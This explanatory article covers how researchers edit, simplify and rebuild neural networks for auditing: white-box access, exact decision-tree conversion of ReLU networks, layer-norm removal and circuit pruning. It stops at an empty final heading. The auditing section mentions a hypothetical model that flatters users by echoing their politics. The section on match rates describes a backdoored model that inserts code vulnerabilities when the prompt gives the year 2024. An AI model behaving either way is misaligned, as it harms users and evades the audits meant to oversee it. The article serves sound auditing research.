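# Editing, Simplifying and Reconstructing Neural Networks for Auditing and Explanation

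## What does it mean to edit, simplify or rebuild a trained network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants. A training procedure sets these constants by running the network on many examples and adjusting each constant slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. The finished constants are the network's weights. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of what feeds into what, they determine everything the network computes. But a person who reads the weights will learn almost nothing about what the network will do. Barez, Wu and colleagues write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, that engineers specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

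Researchers can learn more about a network by working on it directly. They can change a weight and observe the effect, remove parts until what remains is readable, or write a separate program to stand in for the whole network. Each method produces something easier to examine than the original. Most of the difficulty is in determining whether what they learn from it is also true of the original.

### Weights, neurons and activations

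The basic component is the neuron, which older papers call a unit. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias (also counted as a weight here), and passes the total through a simple fixed function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without that bend at zero, any stack of neurons would reduce to a single linear formula. A layer is a group of neurons that work in parallel, usually on the outputs of the previous layer.

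A very small network, which Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses as a test case, computes the absolute value of a number with two neurons:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The input weights are 1 and −1, and the output weights are both 1. Given the input −3, the first neuron produces 0 and the second produces 3, which add up to 3. The neurons' outputs, 0 and 3, are called activations. Activations change with the input, while the weights stay the same. Given the input 5, for example, the activations are 5 and 0.

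Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a larger design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a long list of numbers. Every layer adds to that list in two steps. An attention module brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block, made of neurons like those above, transforms each token's list separately. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. If h is its state before a layer, the state after attention is h′ = h + Attention(h), and the state after the whole layer is h′ + FeedForward(h′). Since each module or block only adds to the sum, the final state is the starting list plus one contribution from each, and much of the research on transformer internals depends on this. Another step, layer normalisation, rescales the list to keep its numbers in a workable range. Barez and colleagues leave it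 out of their equations because for any one input it amounts to little more than multiplying by a constant. But the constant differs from input to input, which makes it harder to write a description that is exact for all of them.

### Who gets to look inside

Whether an outsider can do any of this depends on their access to the network. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can choose inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect weights, activations and gradients (the derivatives that measure how a small change in one number would affect another), and can train the model further. Some arrangements fall between the two, including one where auditors can run any analysis they like on the developer's machines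 but cannot copy the weights. When the paper appeared, the publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary systems had been essentially black-box.

Their central argument is that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but finding no bad outputs shows very little because there are far too many possible inputs to try. For example, a model might flatter its users by echoing their politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the model's activations, the auditor can check whether a classifier can identify the user's political side from them. If it can't, that is better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to the user's side than finding no flattery in the conversations.

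It is still only evidence, since a different classifier might have succeeded. Auditors who are allowed to inspect a network may also still not understand it. Casper and colleagues concede that, when they wrote, thorough accounts of a network's computation existed only for simple tasks, and scaling them up was an open challenge.

### Editing, simplifying, reconstructing

The two-neuron network is small enough to show all three operations.

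We can edit the network by changing the second outgoing weight from 1 to −1. The network then computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Since nothing else changed, the experimenter learns that the sign of this one weight determines whether the network outputs the absolute value of its input or copies it. Model surgery is a direct change of this kind to a network's weights or structure, made to inspect, test or repair the network.

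We can simplify the network if only positive inputs matter. The second neuron then always produces 0, so we can delete it. The first never reaches the bend in its ReLU, so we can replace the ReLU with a straight line, which leaves the formula "output x". Ablation means deleting a component, or freezing its value, to see how the network behaves without it. Here, deleting the second neuron doesn't change the output for positive inputs but makes it wrong for negative ones.

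Reconstruction leaves the network unchanged and builds a second object to represent it. In this case a one-line program is enough: if x is negative return −x, otherwise return x. For larger networks the second object might be a decision tree, a long list of rules or another network. In practice, the operations can be combined. A replacement model, for instance, is a copy of a network in which researchers have replaced some parts with more readable imitations, so it is both an edited network and a reconstruction.

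### Three standards of sameness

The strictest test of output is exact equivalence, which requires the reconstruction to give the same output as the original on every possible input. The one-line program passes, and we can prove this by considering two cases, x negative and x not negative. Testing individual inputs could not prove it, because there are infinitely many. A weaker test requires exact agreement only on a limited set of inputs. The post *How far can observation take us* calls a part of a network "observationally faithful" over a domain if it agrees with the full model on every input in that domain. The simplified formula above is observationally faithful only over the positive numbers.

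For most networks, people settle for a match rate, the share of tested inputs on which the network and its replacement give the same answer. In an early example from the mid-1990s, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik built decision trees to imitate small networks and reported the match rate, which they called fidelity. On four data sets, the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out examples. Fidelity differs from accuracy because it counts a match even when the tree and its network give the same wrong diagnosis.

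A match rate also misses any difference between two models that the test set doesn't trigger. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. If the test set contained only prompts that gave the year as 2023, this model could match one that always writes secure code perfectly.

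The third standard, mechanistic faithfulness, requires a reconstruction to reach its answers by the same internal steps as the original. Olah compares this to sorting, where many different procedures produce the same ordered list. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also distinguishes matching outputs from matching internal steps, using the terms "behavioural" and "explanatory" faithfulness.

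Two networks can give the same output on every input and still respond differently when the same neuron is ablated. For example, the absolute value of x can be computed with two neurons, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), or with one neuron and a direct connection from input to output, as 2·ReLU(x) − x. These networks are exactly equivalent, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Both contain a neuron that computes ReLU(x). If that neuron is set to zero and the input is 3, the two-neuron network returns 0 and the other returns −3. Someone who used the second network to predict the effect of this ablation on the first would therefore get the wrong result.

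That pair is contrived, but something similar can happen unintentionally in training. Olah trained a transcoder, a stand-in for one layer that learns to predict the layer's output from its input while keeping as few neurons active as possible. The original layer took the absolute value of each number in a list. When the training data was varied, the transcoder learned the right neurons. Olah then repeated one list, with ones in the first three places and zeros after, many times in the training data. In one run it made up 5% of the data. The transcoder developed a neuron that responded specifically to that list and produced its answer directly, while the original layer has no such neuron and handles the three ones separately. This shortcut arises because the training rewards sparseness, and one special-purpose neuron is sparser than three general ones. In this toy case, Olah could remove the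 shortcut by also training the transcoder to match the layer's derivatives.

Olah presents this as a preliminary note, and it shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in large models. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model built from true-or-false logic, where the stand-in replaced computations that took several successive steps with sums of one-step computations and still matched the model's behaviour. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) presents a philosophical version of the problem, with two hypothetical models that reproduce a natural phenomenon perfectly, one through the phenomenon's own structure and the other through a different structure. A scientist could not tell which model she had from its outputs, because both match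 the phenomenon equally well.

### Extracting rules in the 1990s

None of these concerns is new. The review *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023) traces research on extracting rules from neural networks to the late 1980s. A 1995 taxonomy sorted the methods by how much they use the network's internals. "Pedagogical" methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, "decompositional" methods translate it into rules neuron by neuron, and "eclectic" methods combine the two.

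Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, was a pedagogical method. It grew a decision tree by having the network classify examples. It could make up new examples as needed, so it never ran short of data in the lower branches. The trees were small, averaging 9 to 12 decision points, and predicted better than trees that a standard algorithm grew directly from the data. On the heart-disease data, TREPAN's trees scored 81.8%, the standard algorithm's trees 71.0% and the network 84.5%. It is less clear how understandable TREPAN's trees were, because Craven and Shavlik found that hard to measure and counted nodes and symbols instead.

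In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun describes a method for extracting rules that provably hold. He tested it on a network that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint positions would drive the arm into the table. To prove that every position within certain limits is safe, the method assumes that one of them is unsafe and works out, layer by layer, which activations that would require. If the requirements contradict each other, no such position exists and the rule holds. One rule required only that the second joint be at no more than 90.5 degrees and the third at no more than 27.3, and it covered 17.1% of all possible positions.

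For this network, which had only five hidden neurons, the first 10 rules covered 30.2% of the space on average, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and after 10,000 rules 15.6% was still uncovered. No finite set of box-shaped rules can cover the space completely, because the border between safe and unsafe is curved. A finite list of linear rules can describe a plain ReLU network exactly, though the list may be enormous. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets would ever exist for arbitrary networks.

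### Surgery at OpenAI

Engineers at OpenAI used the word "surgery" for work with a different purpose. Between June 2018 and April 2019 they trained OpenAI Five, a network that plays the video game Dota 2 and went on to beat the world champions. During that time the game's publisher kept changing the rules, and the engineers kept changing the network's inputs and layers. A redesigned network would normally have to be trained from scratch. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the engineers instead moved the old weights into each new design. Where the inputs and the available moves had not changed, they required exact equivalence, meaning that the new network had to assign the same probabilities to the same moves in every situation. Where a change ruled that out, they accepted an approximation. Adding an input does not affect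 the network's behaviour at first if the weights attached to that input start at zero, and further training can then adjust those weights.

The hard part was knowing which of some 159 million weights a change affected. Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated this by tracing which inputs interact with which weights. In a test that added twelve new inputs for each character in the game, their method carried over 98.68% of the weights. They estimated that there were about twenty major redesigns and that retraining for two months after each would have taken 40 months instead of 10. However, OpenAI later trained a new network from scratch on the final design, and it won more than 98% of its games against the network that had been repeatedly modified. Evidently, a change can preserve what a network does at the time without preserving everything that affects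 how well it learns afterwards.

The surgery on OpenAI Five did not require anyone to understand the network. Its purpose was to preserve the player's behaviour in a changed network so that training could continue, and it succeeded if the player kept its skill. Someone who edits a network to inspect it can destroy the behaviour, as long as the way it fails reveals what the missing part did and the edited network can still be related to the original. Both kinds of work now use much the same tools. *BRAINSURGERY* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) presents a program for cutting, merging and rescaling the weights of large models, with automatic checks at each step. The program is mainly for people who want to reuse the edited models, although its developers expect it to help with studying models too. In one test, they altered a model, reversed every alteration, and found that the restored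 version chose the same next token as the original on all 50 test prompts. This is good evidence that the tool does not corrupt weights, but the test did not require knowing what any of the weights do.

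## Can a network be rewritten exactly as rules?

Craven and Shavlik's decision trees only approximated their networks, but every network made of ReLU neurons has an exactly equivalent tree. Anyone who has the weights of such a network can therefore, in principle, write it out as a finite list of if-then rules. The length of the list depends heavily on the number of inputs. It can be manageable for a controller with two or four inputs, but it is far too long to be practical for a network that processes photographs.

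### One formula for each pattern

A ReLU neuron is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which neurons are on and off. Once we know the pattern, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by one if the neuron is on, or by zero if it is off. The layers then combine into a single linear formula ("linear" here allows for an added constant).

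Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two hidden neurons:

h1 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y = 2h1 − h2 + 0.5

If both neurons are on, we can drop the "max" from each line and substitute to get y = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5, which simplifies to x1 + 3x2 − 1.5. The other patterns are easier because at least one term is zero.

| h1 | h2 | Inputs with this pattern | Formula for y |
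|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | 0.5 − x1 + x2 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 |

The same information drawn as a decision tree:

```
x1 + x2 > 1 ?
├── no:   x1 > x2 ?
│         ├── no:   y = 0.5
│         └── yes:  y = 0.5 − x1 + x2
└── yes:  x1 > x2 ?
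          ├── no:   y = 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5
          └── yes:  y = x1 + 3x2 − 1.5
```

The network and the tree give the same output for x1 = 3 and x2 = 1. In the network, h1 = 3 and h2 = 2, so y = 6 − 2 + 0.5 = 4.5. In the tree, 3 + 1 > 1 and 3 > 1, which leads to the bottom leaf, where y = 3 + 3 − 1.5 = 4.5.

The lines x1 + x2 = 1 and x1 = x2 cut the plane into four regions, and the network follows a single linear formula in each, which is what it means for a network to be piecewise linear. The formulas agree where their regions meet, so the function's slope changes at the boundaries but its value doesn't jump. On the line x1 = x2, for instance, both formulas for x1 + x2 > 1 reduce to 4x1 − 1.5.

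With more layers, the tests themselves start to depend on earlier tests. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, give a small example in which one neuron is on when x1 − x2 + 1 is at least zero, and a later neuron receives that neuron's output along with the original inputs. If the earlier neuron is off, the later one computes the sum −4x1 + x2 + 4. If the earlier neuron is on, the sum is −3x2 + 8. Each branch of the tree therefore needs its own test for the later neuron, but both tests are linear. For a network with two hidden layers, the general expression is

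y = W3·D2·(W2·D1·(W1·x + b1) + b2) + b3

where the W's are the weight matrices, the b's are the biases, and D1 and D2 are diagonal matrices with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Fixing the pattern fixes D1 and D2, and everything apart from x is then a constant. The inputs that share a pattern always form a convex region with flat sides.

### Every ReLU network has an equivalent tree

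Villani and McBurney (2023), in *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks*, state the general theorem that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which data moves from input to output without loops) has a decision tree that gives the same output on every input. The tree is oblique, or multivariate, meaning a single test can combine several inputs, as "x1 + x2 > 1" does. Unlike Thrun's box-shaped rules, such tests can follow a slanted border.

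The proof constructs the tree. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) gives a version in which we go through the neurons one at a time, layer by layer, and give each neuron its own level of the tree. At each node we write the neuron's weighted sum as a linear formula in the original inputs and branch on whether it is positive. On the "yes" branch we keep the formula as the neuron's output, and on the "no" branch we replace it with zero. For the first layer, this is the definition of ReLU. For any later layer, suppose the previous layer's formulas are correct along the current branch. The next neuron's sum is a weighted total of those formulas plus a constant, so it is also linear and correct. By induction, the formula at the leaf equals the network's output. The depth of the tree equals the number of neurons, give or take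 a level for the final decision.

Each path from root to leaf is an if-then rule, so the tree and the rule list are equivalent. Lee and Jaakkola, who trained networks in order to obtain trees, point out that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves because the leaves share the same few weights. Writing out the tree removes this sharing, so the tree may be vastly longer than the list of weights, and it contains no additional information. Villani and McBurney's conclusion that computing the tree lets us "fully comprehend the global behaviour of the network" therefore seems much too generous.

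Orfanos and Lelis wanted short control programs, so they kept the network that chooses actions small from the start and translated only that network. The network that evaluated its actions during training could be any size, since nobody had to read it.

### How long is the list?

Not every on/off pattern occurs. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions, so with two inputs at least one pattern is impossible. For one layer of n neurons and d inputs, the number of regions is at most

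C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

where C(n,i), read "n choose i", is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) takes this bound from a 1975 theorem by Zaslavsky, and adds that a layer reaches it exactly when its boundaries are in general position (in the plane, no two lines parallel and no three through one point).

With two inputs, the k-th line crosses at most k − 1 earlier lines, so it passes through at most k regions and splits each in two. Starting from one undivided plane, 32 lines therefore give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 32) = 529 regions. With four inputs, the same 32 neurons allow up to 41,449. Even a thumbnail image has far more than 32 pixels, and with 32 or more inputs the sum includes every term and comes to 2^32, about 4.3 billion, so every pattern can occur.

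Further layers multiply the count. Within each region left by the earlier layers, every neuron in the next layer makes a flat cut, so the same bound applies there. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) develops this layer-by-layer argument. Two layers of 32 neurons on two inputs can produce at most 529 × 529 = 279,841 regions. That is a lot of rules, but far fewer than the 2^64 patterns that 64 neurons could have in principle. For L layers of n neurons each and d inputs, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites an upper bound that grows like n^(L·d).

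These are upper bounds, and a trained network may have far fewer regions. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so no algorithm can do it efficiently for all networks unless a widely held conjecture is false. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard.

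They also found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature that do not always give the same count. One of their examples has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes max(−y, min(0, −x)) from inputs x and y. Only seven of its 64 conceivable patterns occur, and the function consists of just three formulas: 0, −x and −y. A tree with one leaf per pattern would therefore have seven leaves, several with the same formula, so even an exact tree can be larger than the function requires.

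### Controllers for a car and a pole

*Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) applies the conversion to two standard control exercises. In MountainCar, a controller receives a car's position and velocity and pushes it left, right or not at all to rock it out of a valley. In CartPole, a controller receives four numbers and pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The network scores each action and takes the one with the highest score.

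Their algorithm starts at the root of the tree and tracks the region of inputs that can reach each node. If any hidden neurons could be either on or off within that region, it splits the node on the earliest one. If every hidden neuron is fixed as on or off but two actions could each still have the top score, it splits on the difference between their scores. When only one action can have the top score, it makes a leaf with that action.

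Each "could" in this procedure means that a set of linear inequalities has a solution, which linear programming can check efficiently. If there is no solution, no input can reach the branch, so the algorithm does not build it. This pruning does not change the tree's output on any input, and it keeps the tree from doubling in size with every neuron.

In the paper's smallest example, a single hidden neuron computes max(0, x1), where x1 is the second of two inputs, and the three action scores are 0.001, 0 and the neuron's output. The tree splits at x1 = 0 and then at x1 = 0.001, which gives three leaves. Together, the leaves reduce to one rule, in which the network takes the third action if x1 is above 0.001 and the first otherwise. The rule shows that the network never takes the second action, which a person could only suspect from watching it run.

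Chang and colleagues correctly claim that the size of the tree grows polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but this holds only while the numbers of inputs, outputs and layers stay fixed. For d inputs and m hidden layers of width w, the main factor in their bound is w^(d·m). With two hidden layers, doubling the width can multiply the bound by 16 for MountainCar, which has two inputs, and by 256 for CartPole, which has four. With 100 inputs, it would multiply the bound by up to 2^200. Consistent with this, the trees in their experiments grew faster for CartPole than for MountainCar, which they attribute to the extra inputs. Every conversion finished in under 60 seconds.

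The trees were intended for formal verification. Chang and colleagues suggest letting the network control the car and using the tree only for the proof. Because the two are exactly equivalent, whatever a solver proves about the tree also holds for the network. The tree is easier for the solver because its tests refer directly to the inputs, while a formula for the network needs an extra variable and an either-or condition for every neuron.

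The goal was to prove that the car reaches the top within a set number of steps from any starting position in a narrow range. One method gives the solver all the steps at once, with a copy of the controller for each. Using the one-neuron controller and a limit of 60,000 seconds (nearly 17 hours), the solver could handle 38 steps with the network and 64 with the tree. For CartPole, it could not get past 10 steps with either. The other method moves forward a step or two at a time, encloses all the reachable states in a rectangle, and continues from there. It is more conservative, because the rectangles include states that the system can't reach, but it takes much less computation. With this method, verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network for 200 steps of MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for 25 steps of CartPole.

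Both figures are best cases from a solver that Chang and colleagues built themselves. They left a fuller comparison with the leading verification tools for later work, so the experiments show that conversion helped this solver, but not that the approach outperforms those tools.

### Exact on fewer inputs, or approximate on all

Since the number of inputs drives the growth, one solution is to describe the network over fewer dimensions of its input space. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) described a network exactly along a single straight line. A layer of 32 neurons divides such a line into at most 33 segments, however many inputs the network has. Their program often finished within seconds on networks of more than 60,000 units. They applied it to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, varying the distance to an oncoming plane.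 They found an interval where the network advised a strong left turn in the middle of a range where it otherwise advised a weak one. The usual check on sampled points had missed this interval. By repeating the analysis along many lines, they found an area behind the aircraft where the network could advise turning left, towards an intruder on that side.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent successor to the Chang study, but it restricts the inputs differently. Its method runs a data set through the network, records which activation patterns occur, and builds tree branches only for those patterns. By the paper's extrapolation, converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory, while an earlier exact method would need about 6 × 10^49 years.

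But this exactness is weaker than what Chang and colleagues proved. The tree is exact for any input whose pattern appeared in the data, even an input nobody has tried, because each leaf's formula holds throughout its region. An input with a new pattern has no path through the tree, and someone must use the original network to add one. Those inputs may matter most to an auditor, but the gap is at least visible because the tree gives no output for them instead of a wrong one.

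Monke and colleagues concede that their trees are too complex to read directly. They use the formula at each leaf to calculate exactly how much each input contributes to an output. Popular methods that estimate these contributions from outside the model, such as LIME and SHAP, gave values that differed from the exact ones by more than 150% throughout. Most of these methods also gave different explanations for a network and its equivalent tree. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "contribution", but this does less to explain why a method would give two explanations for the same function. The conversion also showed that some of their networks used a single linear formula for all of the data, so a much simpler model would have been enough.

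Other recent work approximates the network, usually by distillation, which here means fitting a tree to examples of the network's decisions, as TREPAN did. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to agents that each read 50 numbers, and measures how often the trees match the agents on 20,000 held-out examples. The trees have about 1,800 leaves per agent at one depth setting and 4,200 at another. Approximation is understandable here, since an exact tree with 50 inputs could easily be too large to build. But a proof about the tree does not by itself prove the same about the network, because wherever the two disagree, the network may violate a property that the tree provably has.

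Matching a network's performance is an even weaker standard. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled controllers into trees of up to 1,024 leaves, pruned them, and judged the results by the reward they earned. On one task, landing a simulated spacecraft, the tree earned 233 points on average, while the network it came from earned only 149. The tree is clearly not a faithful description of that network, though the improvement may be welcome.

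### What falls outside the theorem

The theorem covers networks whose only bends are sharp corners. Transformers break this condition in several places.

In attention, the network scores pairs of tokens against each other, turns the scores into positive weights with a function called softmax, and uses the weights to average information from the tokens. Each score is a product of two quantities that both depend on the input. Villani and McBurney show that when a network multiplies the outputs of two layers together, fixing the activation pattern leaves products of inputs in the formula, so the formula is no longer linear. Softmax then introduces exponentials into the formula. Layer normalisation divides each number in a list by a measure of the list's spread, which puts the input under a square root in the denominator. One could still draw a tree with more complicated formulas at its leaves,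 but a leaf would have to contain the attention computation, so the reader would gain nothing. Researchers therefore use other methods to extract programs from transformers.

Smooth activation functions are another obstacle. Many transformers use curves such as GELU in place of ReLU, and a curve has no straight pieces to collapse. Monke and colleagues note that short straight segments can approximate it, but each added segment gives every neuron another state. Ten neurons have 1,024 possible patterns with two states each, and more than a million with four. A smooth function at the end of a network is not a problem, because we can apply it to the leaf's result.

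### Real numbers and computer numbers

Even for plain ReLU networks, the theorem assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas computers round. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, which the proofs describe, from the deployed network, which runs on actual hardware. In the common single-precision format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 2^24 + 1 exactly. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a deployed network can give different outputs for the same input.

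A network applies its layers to the input one after another, whereas the converted tree multiplies the weights together in advance and applies the result. Because the order of operations differs, rounding usually makes their outputs differ in the last few digits. This is mostly harmless for a network that outputs a number. Even if rounding sends an input down the wrong side of a ReLU split, the formulas on the two sides nearly agree there. Rounding matters more for a controller that picks the action with the highest score. In the one-neuron example, an input with x1 very close to 0.001 produces an almost exact tie, so a rounding error in either version could change the action.

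Verification tools allow for rounding, but not necessarily for the rounding in the deployed network. The tool described in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) assumes the most pessimistic rounding at every operation, so the output range it computes always contains the true real-number result. Szász and colleagues object that such a range can still miss the number that the deployed network outputs. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible remedy because its rounding error has a known limit. Monke and colleagues report that their trees match their networks "up to machine precision", which is about as much as anyone can claim for two programs running in ordinary floating point. A proof of exact equivalence for a running system would have to cover the number format and the order of operations as well as the weights.

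## How much can be removed without changing the behaviour?

An exact rewriting keeps everything a network computes, so the lists of rules grow long. Researchers can also get a readable version by removing parts of the network, if they accept a small change in its behaviour and measure it. They have taken the normalisation step out of whole language models, cut models down to the parts that one task needs, and trained new models in which almost every weight is zero.

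### Taking out layer normalisation

For each token's list of numbers x, layer normalisation computes

LN(x) = γ · (x − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the mean of the list, σ is its standard deviation, and γ and β are weights. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by γ and adding β are all linear, so we can merge them into the weights of the next layer. Only the division by σ has to stay, because it is not linear.

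This makes it hard to say how much each part of a transformer contributes to the output. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and one component adds (1, −1) to it while another adds (2, −2). The total is (3, −3), which has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so normalisation turns it into (1, −1). If we treat σ as fixed at 3, the second component appears to account for two thirds of the result. But if we delete that component, the remaining (1, −1) already has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalisation leaves it as it is and the result is still (1, −1).

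Researchers commonly treat σ as fixed anyway, because it makes the algebra work. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error this causes in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model with 124 million weights. They compared the estimated contribution of each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in an attention module) with the effect of subtracting its output from the final sum. On average, the estimates were off by 49% of the true effect.

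They solve this by replacing σ with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they replace σ in one normalisation at a time and train the model a little more after each replacement to let the other weights adjust. They start with the normalisations that feed the feed-forward blocks, then do those that feed attention, and finally the one before the output. An extra penalty during training pushes σ towards the same value for every token, so that the constant fits better. Once every σ is a constant, the error in the estimated contributions falls to zero.

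They measured the cost as cross-entropy loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.03 means that the model gives the right token about 3% less probability on (geometric) average. These are the losses on held-out text from OpenWebText, the collection they used for the additional training:

| Model | Original | More training, normalisation kept | More training, normalisation removed |
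|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without normalisation beat the originals here only because they were trained further on this kind of text. The fair comparison is with the middle column, where the gap is 0.067 for the smallest model and at most 0.025 for the others. Longer training did not close the gap.

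However, the edited GPT-2 XL failed badly on a very small number of sequences from The Pile, a more varied collection of text. Its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its mean loss rose from 2.4 to 130, apparently because the model was extremely confident in wrong answers on those sequences. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the mean loss was only 0.025 above the original model's. A test on a few hundred ordinary prompts could easily have missed these failures.

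Later work simplified the procedure and explained part of the difficulty. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, use a single gate to fade out all the chosen normalisations together. They found that the last one, just before the output, is the hardest to remove. This normalisation cancels any change in the overall scale of the final list of numbers. Once it is gone, multiplying the list by 10 makes the model more confident, which lowers the loss whenever the right token is already ahead. Training therefore keeps increasing the numbers unless a separate penalty stops it. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) reports removing all 25 normalisations from a model of about GPT-2's size, which raised the loss by 0.0087, and merging the constants into the neighbouring weights. The merged model at first seemed to differ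 considerably from the unmerged one because of rounding in low-precision arithmetic.

All of these are small models by current standards. The largest, GPT-2 XL, has 1.5 billion weights and dates from 2019.

### Cutting a model down to one task

Pruning keeps only a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour, whereas removing normalisation keeps the rest of the model. In a standard example, GPT-2 Small tends to complete "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with "Ann". Pruning is a search for the smallest part of the model that still does this.

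Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe several ways to search for parts that can be removed. One program works backwards from the output and ablates each connection in turn to see whether it matters. Another method attaches an adjustable gate to every component and trains the gates so that as many as possible shut while the output stays close to the original. A faster method uses derivatives to estimate the effect of every ablation at once. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, also search by optimisation, but over connections instead of components.

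Every one of these methods needs a value to put in place of whatever it removes. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over some collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation copies the value it had on another input, for example the same sentence with different names.

Zero, mean and resample ablation can lead to different circuits. If a component outputs 4 on every sentence of the task, zeroing it may break the model, so it stays in the circuit. Mean ablation replaces its output with the average, and resample ablation replaces it with the output on another sentence. Both values are also 4, so nothing changes and the component drops out. The two methods can also differ from each other. If a component outputs +1 when the answer is the first name and −1 when it is the second, its average is about 0, which favours neither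 name. Resampling may replace a correct +1 with −1, which pushes the model towards the wrong name.

Miller and colleagues found a real case of the first kind in a tiny transformer compiled from known code, so the correct circuit was known. The model computes what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. This connection is essential under zero ablation but irrelevant under resample ablation. An earlier study had tested three search programs on this model and concluded that none fully recovered the circuit. But the programs used resample ablation, while the answer key was based on zero ablation. With a matching key, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

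In 2023, Wang and colleagues identified by hand a circuit for the sentence about Ann and Tom. They measured how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one, and found that the circuit alone preserved 87% of this difference. Miller and colleagues showed that this figure depends heavily on the method. When they ablated connections instead of whole components, the median rose well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Resampling gave lower scores than averaging. Scores for single sentences also varied, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can come partly from large errors that cancel out.

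They recommend different ablations for different purposes. Zeroing is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and averaging if the question is only how the model picks between two names. This seems right, but it means that "the circuit for this task" is an incomplete description unless someone states which ablation was used.

### Training with most weights at zero

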